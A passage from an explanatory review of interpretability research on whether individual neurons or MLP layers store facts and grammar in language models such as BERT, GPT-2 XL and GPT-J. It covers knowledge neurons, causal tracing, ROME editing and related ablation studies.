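The second step compares the paraphrases to remove neurons that passed only because of a particular word or sentence structure. A neuron for the fact should pass whatever the wording, so Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that passed for a large enough share of a fact's prompts. They adjusted the required share for each relation until an average of 2 to 5 neurons per fact remained. The overall average of 4.13 therefore reflects how they set the filter and isn't evidence that BERT uses about four neurons per fact. The first version used a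 cutoff of 0.3 and a required share of 50 percent, and averaged 5.99 neurons per fact.

Zhao and colleagues found no sharp line between a few influential neurons and the rest. When they ranked neurons by effect size and added up the effects, the total kept growing until they had included every neuron. About half of the neurons they sampled lowered the probability of the right answer when their activation rose. The method of Dai and colleagues misses these neurons because it keeps only neurons with high positive scores.

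The paraphrase filter also can't remove a neuron like D in the earlier example, which becomes active whenever the next word should be the name of a city. Every wording of the question about Ireland's capital calls for a city, so D would pass each time. Neuron 1122 in layer 10, an example from the first version, looks like such a case. It counts as a knowledge neuron both for Baku being the capital of Azerbaijan and for the composer Kurt Schwertsik having been born in Vienna. The plans for *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication, include a possible remedy, which is to use prompts that express a different fact in the same way to expose neurons that respond to the type of question.

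A fact's neurons may also change with the wording of the prompt. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reworded prompts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and found that the neurons for the same fact overlapped only partly across wordings.

### What happened when they switched the neurons off

Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. Dai and colleagues also used the same selection procedure but scored neurons by their activation. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability by only 1.47 percent. In the first version of the paper, zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability by 37.03 percent and doubling their activations raised it by 46.42 percent. The replication, which used a variant of BERT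 that ignores capital letters, produced similar results.

The reported changes in probability are relative, so a fall of 29 percent takes an answer from 0.60 to 0.43. The combined probability of the other answers then rises from 0.40 to 0.57. If they all grow in proportion, the right answer still ranks first unless a single rival started at about 0.30 or more. When the right answer still ranks first, BERT still recalls the fact, and the neurons aren't necessary for it.

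The same relative drop can also stand for very different contributions from the neurons:

| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in log-odds | Does the answer still rank first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 3.7 | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.70 | yes, unless one rival was already strong |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.36 | it probably didn't before |
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.34 | it almost certainly didn't before |

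The last two rows matter because BERT gets many of these facts wrong. In the first version, even with every neuron intact, it named the right birthplace only 2.62 percent of the time and the right occupation 1.09 percent. Dai and colleagues don't mention excluding such facts from the zeroing test. If BERT never gave the right answer, zeroing neurons can lower that answer's probability but can't show that recall depends on them.

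An average drop of 29 percent could mean that BERT lost about three facts in ten completely while the others barely changed, or that nearly all of them dropped moderately. These results would have different implications for whether recall needs the neurons. Counting how often BERT's top answer changed from right to wrong would have distinguished them.

### What the comparisons rule out

Some of the drop follows from how Dai and colleagues selected the neurons. They chose neurons because the probability of the answer depended on them in the ParaRel prompts, and then zeroed the same neurons in the same prompts. When they tested which sentences activate the neurons, they collected new sentences through Bing because reusing ParaRel would be "somewhat unfair", but they did not use new prompts for the zeroing test.

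However, the selection doesn't guarantee an effect this large. Four neurons are about 0.01 percent of the model's total, and zeroing them reduces the answer's probability by more than a quarter. So a few neurons at the position of the blank can have a large influence on a particular answer, whatever they store.

The comparison with highly active neurons rules out another explanation, that a large disturbance is enough to do the damage. Zeroing those neurons removes a lot of signal but hardly harms the answer. The comparison is still weak in one respect, because Dai and colleagues picked the active neurons without regard to their influence on the answer. Zeroing almost any neurons picked for influence would do more harm, whether or not they had anything to do with facts. The method can also find influential neurons for other kinds of blank, and Niu and colleagues later used it to find neurons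 for grammar.

The zeroing test did not compare the located neurons with random ones. Huang and colleagues added this comparison in GPT-J. Zeroing the neurons that the method located lowered the probability of the right answer in 72.4 percent of cases, while zeroing equally many random neurons lowered it in 82.6 percent. Doubling the located neurons raised the probability in 85.1 percent of cases, compared with 72.3 percent for random neurons. These figures record only the direction of each change. The direction alone doesn't single out the located neurons, but they may still have had much larger effects.

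In the first version, Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on an unrelated fact, whose probability fell by only 0.39 percent. This is good evidence that the neurons don't matter equally to everything BERT predicts. In the replication, the probability of unrelated facts fell slightly more, perhaps because, as the programmers suspected, the sampling sometimes paired a fact with another entry for the same fact. But if the neurons for Ireland's capital have no effect on the official language of the Solomon Islands, they could still be neurons for Ireland, for the word "Dublin" or for city names in general. Dai and colleagues didn't zero the neurons on the matched questions that would distinguish these possibilities.

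The Bing sentences partly fill the gap. In the first version, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.451 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out. On sentences that mentioned only the subject, with a random word blanked out, the average was 0.020. The subject's name alone therefore barely activates them, which is evidence against the idea that they are neurons for Ireland. But the two kinds of sentence also differ in which word is blanked out. A neuron for city names would give the same result, because it would be active where "Dublin" is missing and inactive where a random word is missing.

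With "Baku" blanked out, the neurons for the capital of Azerbaijan had an average activation of 9.40 on "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" and only 0.64 on "Villa, Baku, Azerbaijan". The city is missing from both, so as a group these neurons also seem to respond to the idea of a capital. The pattern would fit neurons for the relation "capital of" just as well as neurons for this one fact. The activations show what the neurons encode, but they don't show whether BERT needs them to recall the fact.

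### Erasing and updating facts

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by overwriting the output vectors of neurons that recurred across many of a relation's facts. For birthplaces, this raised the perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996, while the perplexity on other relations barely moved, from 120.3 to 121.6. But BERT could hardly recall these birthplaces even before the edit, which lowered the typical probability of the right answer from about 0.07 percent to 0.03 percent.

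The first version gives accuracies instead, which show more directly whether BERT lost facts it could recall. Overwriting 18 neurons lowered its accuracy on people's citizenship from 43.33 to 26.44 percent, about three fifths of the original level. Overwriting 27 lowered its accuracy on where people worked from 32.40 to 12.80 percent, about two fifths of the original. These losses may overstate how much BERT needed the neurons. The edit replaced their output vectors with the vector for an unknown word, so the neurons added a misleading signal instead of nothing.

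The erasure also depends on many facts sharing neurons. In the first version, a neuron qualified only if it was a knowledge neuron for at least five facts of the relation. Such neurons can't be specific to one fact, but they could still be part of an overlapping code like the one with four neurons and six capitals.

To update a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output vectors of its knowledge neurons and added the new answer's. In an early success, changing four neurons turned BERT's answer to "Steve Jobs works for" from "Microsoft" into "Apple". In the final experiment, the new answer came first in 34.4 percent of cases. The code released with the paper, *knowledge-neurons*, gives the old answer's vector a weight of 1 and the new answer's a weight of 8. Any neuron that is active at the blank could push the model toward a new word once its output vector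 contains eight copies of that word's vector. A successful update therefore shows that the neuron is a good place to insert an answer, but not that the old answer came from there.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fill-in-the-blank questions with one-word answers, although texts often express facts less directly, and that they left open whether a model can reason with what these neurons store. They also acknowledge testing only BERT, but expected the method to carry over easily to other models. The method does run on other models, but the neurons it finds there may behave differently. Balogh found that zeroing the ones in GPT-2's last layer made the right answer more likely.

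## Restoring, removing and editing whole layers in GPT models

The search for knowledge neurons in BERT covered only the position of the blank. From 2022, researchers working with GPT models studied an earlier position, where the model processes the name of the subject. GPT models process text from left to right, so in "The Space Needle is in downtown" the model processes the subject several tokens before it produces "Seattle". Some experimenters restored parts of a damaged run, and others removed parts of a normal run or edited the weights. Most of them worked on whole layers. One MLP layer of GPT-2 XL, the model in the best-known of these studies, has 6,400 neurons, so an experiment on a whole layer can narrow down the region involved in recall but cannot show whether any single neuron is necessary.

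### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, using 1,000 statements that it completes correctly. The method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt and the experimenter records its internal states.
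2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but resets one state, at one position and layer, to its clean value. The later layers then continue as usual.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability was 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, so the noise lowered it by about 18.5 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. States near the output at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the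 model computes its answer from them.

To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of only MLP layers or only attention layers. Restoring a single MLP layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring ten MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention layers recovered only 1.6. Restoring MLP layers 13 to 22 recovered the most. These are averages, and individual prompts can differ. In a question about the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last token of the name.

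In another test, Meng and colleagues again restored the residual stream at a subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. It seems that a clean vector in a low layer identifies the subject, but the MLPs above it still have to process it before it can contribute to the answer.

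The experiment disabled the MLPs at that position together, so it is evidence that the model needs them as a group, at least for the restored signal to have an effect. But it held them at values that came from a garbled name, so spoofing may account for part of the effect of disabling them.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

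### Why restoring a state doesn't test necessity

Causal tracing tests whether restoring a state can recover the answer when most other information about the subject is missing, while ablation tests whether the model can still answer without that state when everything else is intact. The earlier example with neurons A and B, which each add 3 to the log-odds of "Dublin", shows how much the results can differ. Suppose noise on the word "Ireland" switches off both neurons and changes nothing else.

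| Run | Log-odds | Probability of "Dublin" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 0.993 |
| Corrupted (A and B off) | −1 | 0.269 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 2 | 0.881 |
| Clean, with A removed | 2 | 0.881 |

The noise lowers the probability by 0.724. Restoring A recovers 84 percent of that drop, which makes A look decisive. But removing A from the clean run lowers the probability by only 16 percent of that amount, and the model still answers "Dublin". B gives exactly the same figures, so the two neurons' shares of the effect under tracing would add up to 169 percent.

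A neuron can also be necessary without being sufficient. If the rest of the model favored "Cork" by 4 instead of 1, the log-odds would be 2 with both neurons, −1 with one and −4 with neither. Removing A alone would then lose the correct answer, but restoring A alone in the corrupted run would not recover it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, describe these cases as logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, so restoring inputs one at a time reveals them all, while removing them one at a time reveals none. The results are reversed for an AND gate, which needs every input. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two procedures.

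The ten-layer windows are a separate limitation. Ten MLP layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons, and a window's effect could come from a few dozen of them or from most of them. The negligible effect of a single layer suggests that the effect is spread across the layers. Raising a probability from 8.5 to 15 percent, about what the best window achieved, takes an increase of about 0.65 in the log-odds. If ten layers contributed equally, each would add 0.065, which on its own would raise the probability by only half a percentage point. But a single layer would also have a negligible effect if the layers worked like an AND gate, where all the inputs are required, and then each layer could be necessary.

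### Blocking attention and canceling MLP updates

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) instead removed parts of normal runs. They studied GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly.

The first experiment blocked attention between chosen positions in nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Setting an attention score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the last position can no longer draw on, for example, the tokens of "Beats Music" in "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation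 ("is owned by") before the subject.

These drops show that the model relies on both paths, but they don't show how often it stopped giving the correct answer. Information may also have reached the last position through layers outside the blocked window.

Geva and colleagues next tested what information about the subject the model has gathered by the time attention reads it. They compared the residual stream at the subject's last token with the vocabulary and took the 50 best-matching tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers, to nearly 50 percent in the upper ones.

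To find the source of these words, they set the additions from ten consecutive layers at that position to zero. Canceling the early MLPs reduced the share of words related to the subject by about 88 percent, while canceling attention reduced it by less than 30 percent. This supports the view that GPT-2 XL depends on MLPs at the subject's position, although it points to lower layers than causal tracing had. However, setting ten layers to zero is a drastic intervention, and the experiment measured related words rather than the answer itself.

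Geva and colleagues also tested whether the answer depended on this enrichment of the subject's vector. When they gave the later attention layers an early, unenriched version of the vector, those layers produced the answer up to 50 percent less often. They counted an attention layer as producing the answer if, of all the words in the vocabulary, the model's answer best matched what the layer added at the last position. In unmodified runs, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2 percent of prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was evidently selecting it from many candidates.

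From these results they described recall in three steps:

1. Early MLPs add many of the subject's properties to the vector at its last token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching property from the subject's vector.

Some of the knowledge also seemed to lie in the attention heads. When attention produced the answer, the weights of at least one head directly linked a subject token to that answer in 30.2 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. These percentages are rough because the comparison with the vocabulary is approximate, especially in early layers.

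The relative importance of MLPs and attention may depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but reports that factual recall depends more on attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

### The neurons behind one kind of lookup

If early MLPs add facts about the subject, the next step is to find which of their neurons do it. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to do this for one narrow task. They gave Pythia-2.8b prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent.

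The task requires the model to combine the parts of a name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that does not imply that someone named Michael Duncan did. A model that only added up evidence from first names and surnames would get such cases wrong.

The Google DeepMind team first reduced the model to the parts the task requires. The first two attention layers bring the tokens of the name together at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into information about the person, and attention heads in higher layers extract the sport. When the team replaced everything above layer 16 with a simple readout derived from one attention head, accuracy was still 98 percent. When they also removed the rest of the prompt and the attention layers from layer 2 onward, they could read the sport after layer 6 with 85 percent accuracy. This fits the three-step account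 well and shows that a short stack of MLPs is enough for most of these athletes.

Tracing recall to individual neurons was much harder than tracing it to five layers. The simplest idea was that each important neuron is active for particular full names, such as "Michael Jordan", but not for "Michael" or "Jordan" alone, and then adds everything the model can recall about the person. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. The Google DeepMind team found nine facts about him that the model could recall. They replaced the activation of each neuron in the five layers with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the log-probability of each correct answer changed.

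The effects on different facts about Jordan were almost uncorrelated. Only the effects on his NBA draft year and the year he played in the Olympics were moderately correlated, perhaps because both answers are years. Using values from another athlete instead of averages gave similar results. So different facts about Jordan mostly depend on different neurons, which is evidence against a single Jordan neuron that supplies all his properties. However, the team warned that later components may compensate when one neuron is missing.

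They also measured how much of the work of combining names happens inside a single neuron. Let f be the neuron's average activation for a kind of name. The measure is:

f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael, other surname) − f(other first name, Jordan) + f(neither)

This measure is zero for a neuron that only adds up the two parts of a name, and positive for one that responds specifically to the combination. The team calculated it before and after each neuron's nonlinear function. For the median neuron with a direct effect on the sport, only about 23 percent of the combining happened in the neuron itself, and the rest happened in earlier neurons. Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers also damaged recall, especially cutting those from layer 2. The lookup therefore takes several stages, and the neurons that add "baseball" at the end depend on others that may have no visible connection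 with the sport.

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 stood out. In a random pair of one baseball player and one other athlete, it was more active for the baseball player 89 percent of the time. It also raised the score of "baseball" in the output. The team measured the model's average loss on baseball players, which is the average negative log-probability of the right answer, with the neuron intact and with it removed in two ways. The loss can be converted into a typical probability of the right answer.

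| Neuron 6045 | Average loss | Typical probability of "baseball" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.167 | 85% |
| Replaced with its average | 0.284 | 75% |
| Set to zero | 0.559 | 57% |

This neuron isn't necessary for a typical baseball player, because the answer keeps a probability above 50 percent and still ranks first. It may be necessary for players whose answer has a lower probability to begin with. Setting the neuron to zero raised the loss more than three times as much as setting it to its average value, so the choice of replacement value matters even for a single neuron.

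Neuron 6045 also isn't specific to any one fact. It promotes the same answer for many players, and part of its role is to amplify information earlier layers have already added. In ordinary text it responded to unrelated things too, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

Nanda and colleagues think they mostly failed to explain the lookup at the level of neurons. They suspect there may be little to explain, because the model has to memorize each athlete separately and nothing in training favors arranging thousands of memorized associations in a way that people can read. They also point out that 1,500 facts are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers.

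### Editing a fact where tracing locates it

Meng and colleagues also used editing to argue that the middle MLPs store facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the output vectors of the neurons in one MLP layer. In the notation used earlier, where neuron i adds aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, the edit is:

new vᵢ = vᵢ + uᵢΛ

Λ is one vector shared by the whole layer, and uᵢ sets how much of it neuron i receives. The layer's output therefore changes by Λ times the sum of aᵢuᵢ. ROME chooses these values so that the change produces the new answer when the model processes the subject's name, and is as small as possible on other text. The subject's "key" is a pattern of activity across the whole layer, so no single neuron has to represent the subject.

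In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new, false answer more probable than the true one on all the edited prompts and on 96.4 percent of paraphrases, though an edit did not carry over to the reversed statement. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Edits generalized best when made at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, around layer 18, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

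Earlier work had compared averages over many facts, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that for many of them the largest effect was outside layers 4 to 9, the range that the standard editing methods change. For some facts the effect peaked in layers 1 to 3, and for others in layers 16 to 20. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts whose effect peaks there.

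They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99, for example, scores 0.97 / 0.98, or 99 percent. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

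Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain.

| Information used to predict edit success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changed | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The result also held for other editing methods and tasks, which matters because ROME alone may have left little to explain. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others. Hase and colleagues tried four methods on five tasks, including erasing the true answer and making it more probable. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation, which left plenty of room for tracing to improve the prediction, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Locating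 facts by zeroing states instead of restoring them also gave no useful guide to where to edit.

### Why edits work in the wrong place

An edit can change a model's answer without removing the old fact, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and the new answer can outweigh the old one. Suppose layer 18 adds 3 to the logit of "Dublin". An edit in layer 6 that ends up adding 8 to the logit of "Cork" can change the answer even though layer 18 still adds 3 to the logit of "Dublin".

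Hase and colleagues offer a possible explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see a problem with it, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, and one would expect it to matter where information enters. They leave this problem unresolved. They also suggest that tracing measures which states carry information about the answer, while an edit's success depends on where new information can best enter.

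Tracing could still be right about where the information is, and it correctly suggested that the last token of the subject is a good position for edits, at least on average. But the results undermine using edits to prove storage, because an experimenter who edits only the suggested location can't tell whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights. Nobody knew the true location of the facts in these models, a problem that later experiments avoided by placing facts in chosen weights.

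### Editing about twenty neurons

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with individual neurons in *Precise Localization of Memories*, editing GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by changing only about 20 neurons per fact. They scored each neuron by its direct contribution to the answer, which is its activation at the last prompt token multiplied by the amount its output vector adds to the answer's logit. For an actress whose country of citizenship is India, the highest-scoring neuron in GPT-J promoted words such as "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". Most of the neurons they chose were in higher layers than the layers ROME edits.

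The method then learns a vector to add to each neuron's output vector so that the model gives the new answer. To test whether the choice of neurons mattered, Pan and colleagues applied the same procedure to random neurons. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer, how often it did so when the prompt used another name for the subject, and how often other facts about the subject stayed the same.

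| Model | Neurons edited | New answer | New answer under another name | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | chosen | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-J | random | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 | chosen | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| Llama 2 | random | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3 | chosen | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3 | random | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

In both Llama models, editing random neurons produced the new answer almost as reliably as editing the chosen ones. A successful edit is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron took part in recalling the old answer. The choice of location still matters somewhat, because editing the chosen neurons worked better than editing random ones, by 11 to 30 percentage points, when the subject was referred to by another name. The chosen neurons' activity presumably depends less on the exact wording of the name.

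In the last column of the table, ROME kept only 37 to 49 percent of the other facts about the subject. Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement over ROME to more precise localization, but editing random neurons preserved those facts nearly as well, and in GPT-J slightly better. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from changing a few neurons at the end of the prompt instead of a whole layer's response to the subject's name.

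The choice of layer also mattered little. When Pan and colleagues restricted the edit in Llama 2 to a single layer, the edit succeeded at least 99 percent of the time in each of the five layers they tried, which ranged from layer 5 to layer 25.

The same study tested the method that Dai and colleagues had used to update facts in BERT. In GPT-J, it produced the new answer for 18.1 percent of facts, compared with 21.5 percent for the unedited model. Meng and colleagues had seen a similar failure in GPT-2 XL. These failures are weak evidence against the neurons themselves. A learned vector works even in random neurons, so the fixed word vectors that this method adds may have caused them.

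### Sites that move during further training

Even a correct location may become outdated if developers keep training the model. Chen and colleagues studied this in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They divided each model into components, such as one weight matrix of an attention head or an MLP, and measured how much each connection between components affected the output on a task. They then trained the model further and added up how much these effects changed.

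The connections of attention components changed much more than those of MLPs, and connections changed least on factual tasks. On two sets of factual questions, the total change for MLPs in Mistral was 0.46 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.41 × 10⁻⁵. On two tasks that involve continuing a repeated pattern or reversing a list, it was 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.74 × 10⁻⁵.

The researchers also tested whether knowing the original location helped with training. On arithmetic, they trained only the 800 components that mattered most at the start and froze everything else. This worked better than training the whole model, but hardly better than training 800 random components with the same proportion of attention and MLP components, so the benefit came mainly from training fewer weights.

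Locating components helped slightly more with factual material. When researchers tried to make Mistral forget hazardous biological knowledge, its error rate on questions about that knowledge (higher means more forgetting) reached 73.6 percent with the located components, 71.6 percent with random ones and 68.5 percent with the whole model. Its accuracy on separate questions covering knowledge it was supposed to retain was 45.7, 44.1 and 46.7 percent, respectively. Chen and colleagues argue that location looks useful in such studies because factual components move so little, but an advantage of two percentage points over random components is still small.

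Their components are also far larger than neurons. A fact could keep depending on the same MLP matrix while different neurons inside it took over the contribution, and the measurements would not show the change. For arithmetic, they got better results by training a copy of the whole model, locating the components that mattered in the trained copy, and then training only those components in the original.

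## Grammar neurons found by the same method

Niu and colleagues used the method for finding knowledge neurons to look for grammar neurons. With grammar, they could count how often switching off a neuron changed the model's choice of word, and they found that it rarely did. They concluded that MLP weights don't store knowledge, a stronger claim than those counts can support.

### A plural neuron and a singular neuron

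The test sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs in a single feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". Leaving out the determiner gives the cloze prompt "Carl cures __ horses", which has a right answer and one obvious wrong answer. A question about a capital has no single obvious wrong answer, because any other city would be equally wrong. The test suits BERT because BERT can read the noun after the blank.

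The main set has 1,000 sentence pairs and 283 combinations of determiner and noun. For each combination, Niu and colleagues put the two words into all 1,000 sentences and looked for neurons that scored highly across them. Dai and colleagues had only about nine wordings per fact.

The method found neuron 1094 in layer 9 (counting from zero) in 100 percent of the combinations with "these" or "those", and in none with "this" or "that". It found neuron 2096 in layer 10 only with "this" or "that". The main text gives the rates as 93 and 75 percent respectively, and the appendix gives 88 and 81 percent.

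BERT does not have exactly one neuron for each grammatical number. Neuron 1835 in layer 11 came up in 92 percent of the combinations with "this" and 90 percent of those with "that", at least as often as neuron 2096. Niu and colleagues left it out because it scored very highly in 3 percent of the combinations with "these", and because the effect of zeroing it did not separate singular from plural words well. So at least one other neuron strongly influences the singular determiners, and it was still working when they switched off neuron 2096.

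They then zeroed each of the two neurons and measured the probabilities of 24 determiners and adjectives. Without the plural neuron, every plural determiner became significantly less probable, including "two" and "several", which they had not used to find the neuron. Most singular words became more probable, and words that go with either number changed little. This is better evidence of influence than Dai and colleagues had for facts, because the effect extended beyond the words used to select the neuron. Zeroing the singular neuron had a weaker and roughly opposite effect.

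### How often the choice changed

BERT counts as correct on a minimal pair if it gives the right determiner a higher probability than the wrong one. The table shows how often it was correct before and after the researchers suppressed the number neurons.

| Sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regular noun ("those horses") | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular noun ("those oases") | 99.5% | 96.9% |
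| Adjective and regular noun ("these gray books") | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Adjective and irregular noun ("that purple octopus") | 97.4% | 95.4% |

The largest drop, 5.2 percentage points, corresponds to 52 of 1,000 sentences. The shifts in probability may still have been large. If zeroing a neuron halves the probability of "those" and doubles that of "that", the choice changes only if "those" was less than four times as probable as "that". Measured by changed choices, the number neurons are necessary in at most about one sentence in twenty, presumably where BERT's preference for the correct word was already weak.

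That result comes from removing only one or two of 36,864 neurons, and removing more could do greater damage. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), tested larger sets in seven newer models. For each of 67 grammatical patterns in BLiMP, they used half of the sentences to find the 1 percent of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then zeroed those units and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in Google's Gemma.

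The units in these tests were single dimensions of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for BERT. But they also show that units can encode something without the model needing them for it. Some patterns activated almost the same units in both halves of the sentences, and others did so less consistently, but this consistency did not predict how much accuracy fell when the researchers zeroed the units.

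*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a larger effect. Disabling 5,228 neurons, 1.1 percent of those in a 32-layer model, changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2 percent of the time. A changed category isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because both a noun and an adjective can follow "the".

### Why failed fact edits don't fill the gap

For facts, Niu and colleagues rely on a different kind of evidence. In *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), Yao, Wang and colleagues used knowledge neurons to give models new answers. The edits succeeded 1.66 to 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues consider these rates too low to support the idea that the neurons store facts.

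These percentages measure reliability, which is how often an edited model gives the intended new answer, whereas the 5.2 percent for grammar measures how often a model stops making its original choice. If an edit meant to change "Dublin" to "Cork" produced "Galway" instead, its reliability would be zero, even though the model had stopped answering "Dublin".

In the tests by Yao and colleagues, reliability was lowest, at 1.66 percent, for GPT-J on a dataset of false facts. The edits in that test also changed about 42 percent of the answers they should have left alone, so editing the neurons evidently had a large effect on GPT-J, but rarely the intended one. ROME, which changes a whole MLP layer, succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on the same model and data. Neither set of figures measures how often a model loses a fact when an experimenter sets its knowledge neurons to zero.

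### The effect on "scattered"

Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable. "Scattered" doesn't require a plural noun, as in "scattered rioting", but plural nouns follow it more often. "Any", "all" and "unified" showed a similar but smaller bias. Niu and colleagues infer that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

The side effect is good evidence that the neuron does more than enforce agreement between determiner and noun. It is weaker evidence that the neuron reflects only how often words occur together. Niu and colleagues trace the link between "scattered" and plural nouns to the word's meaning, and a neuron that represented "several things are coming" would also make "scattered" more probable. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

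### Do facts and grammar share a mechanism?

Niu and colleagues also compared how concentrated the two kinds of neurons are. Before they adjusted the filter, the search found an average of 1.9 to 9.8 neurons in BERT for the various determiner patterns and 0.2 to 29 for the factual relations. They also measured how similar the neurons' scores were from prompt to prompt. They scaled each prompt's list of scores to length 1, stacked the n lists into a matrix and took its largest singular value, σ:

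R² = (σ² − 1) / (n − 1)

R² is 1 if all prompts give the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. R² was between 0.55 and 0.67 for determiners and between 0.21 and 0.87 for facts. Both kinds of neurons were mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may handle both grammar and facts.

The similarity could also come from the search method. The search covers only the position of the blank, where neurons in the upper layers act almost directly on the output, so it might find neurons like these for any regularity in the missing word.

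Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested the idea of a shared mechanism more directly in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* In five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they looked for circuits, small sets of components and connections that can perform a task when everything else receives values from a different prompt. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and the others included naming a country's capital. Two tasks' circuits typically shared only 11 percent of the connections found in either circuit, compared with 43 percent for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

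The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The language-form tasks grouped together and the two capital tasks formed a separate pair, based on which circuits could perform them. But every circuit included every MLP layer. So grammar and factual recall seem to depend on the same layers but largely on different connections, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for both.

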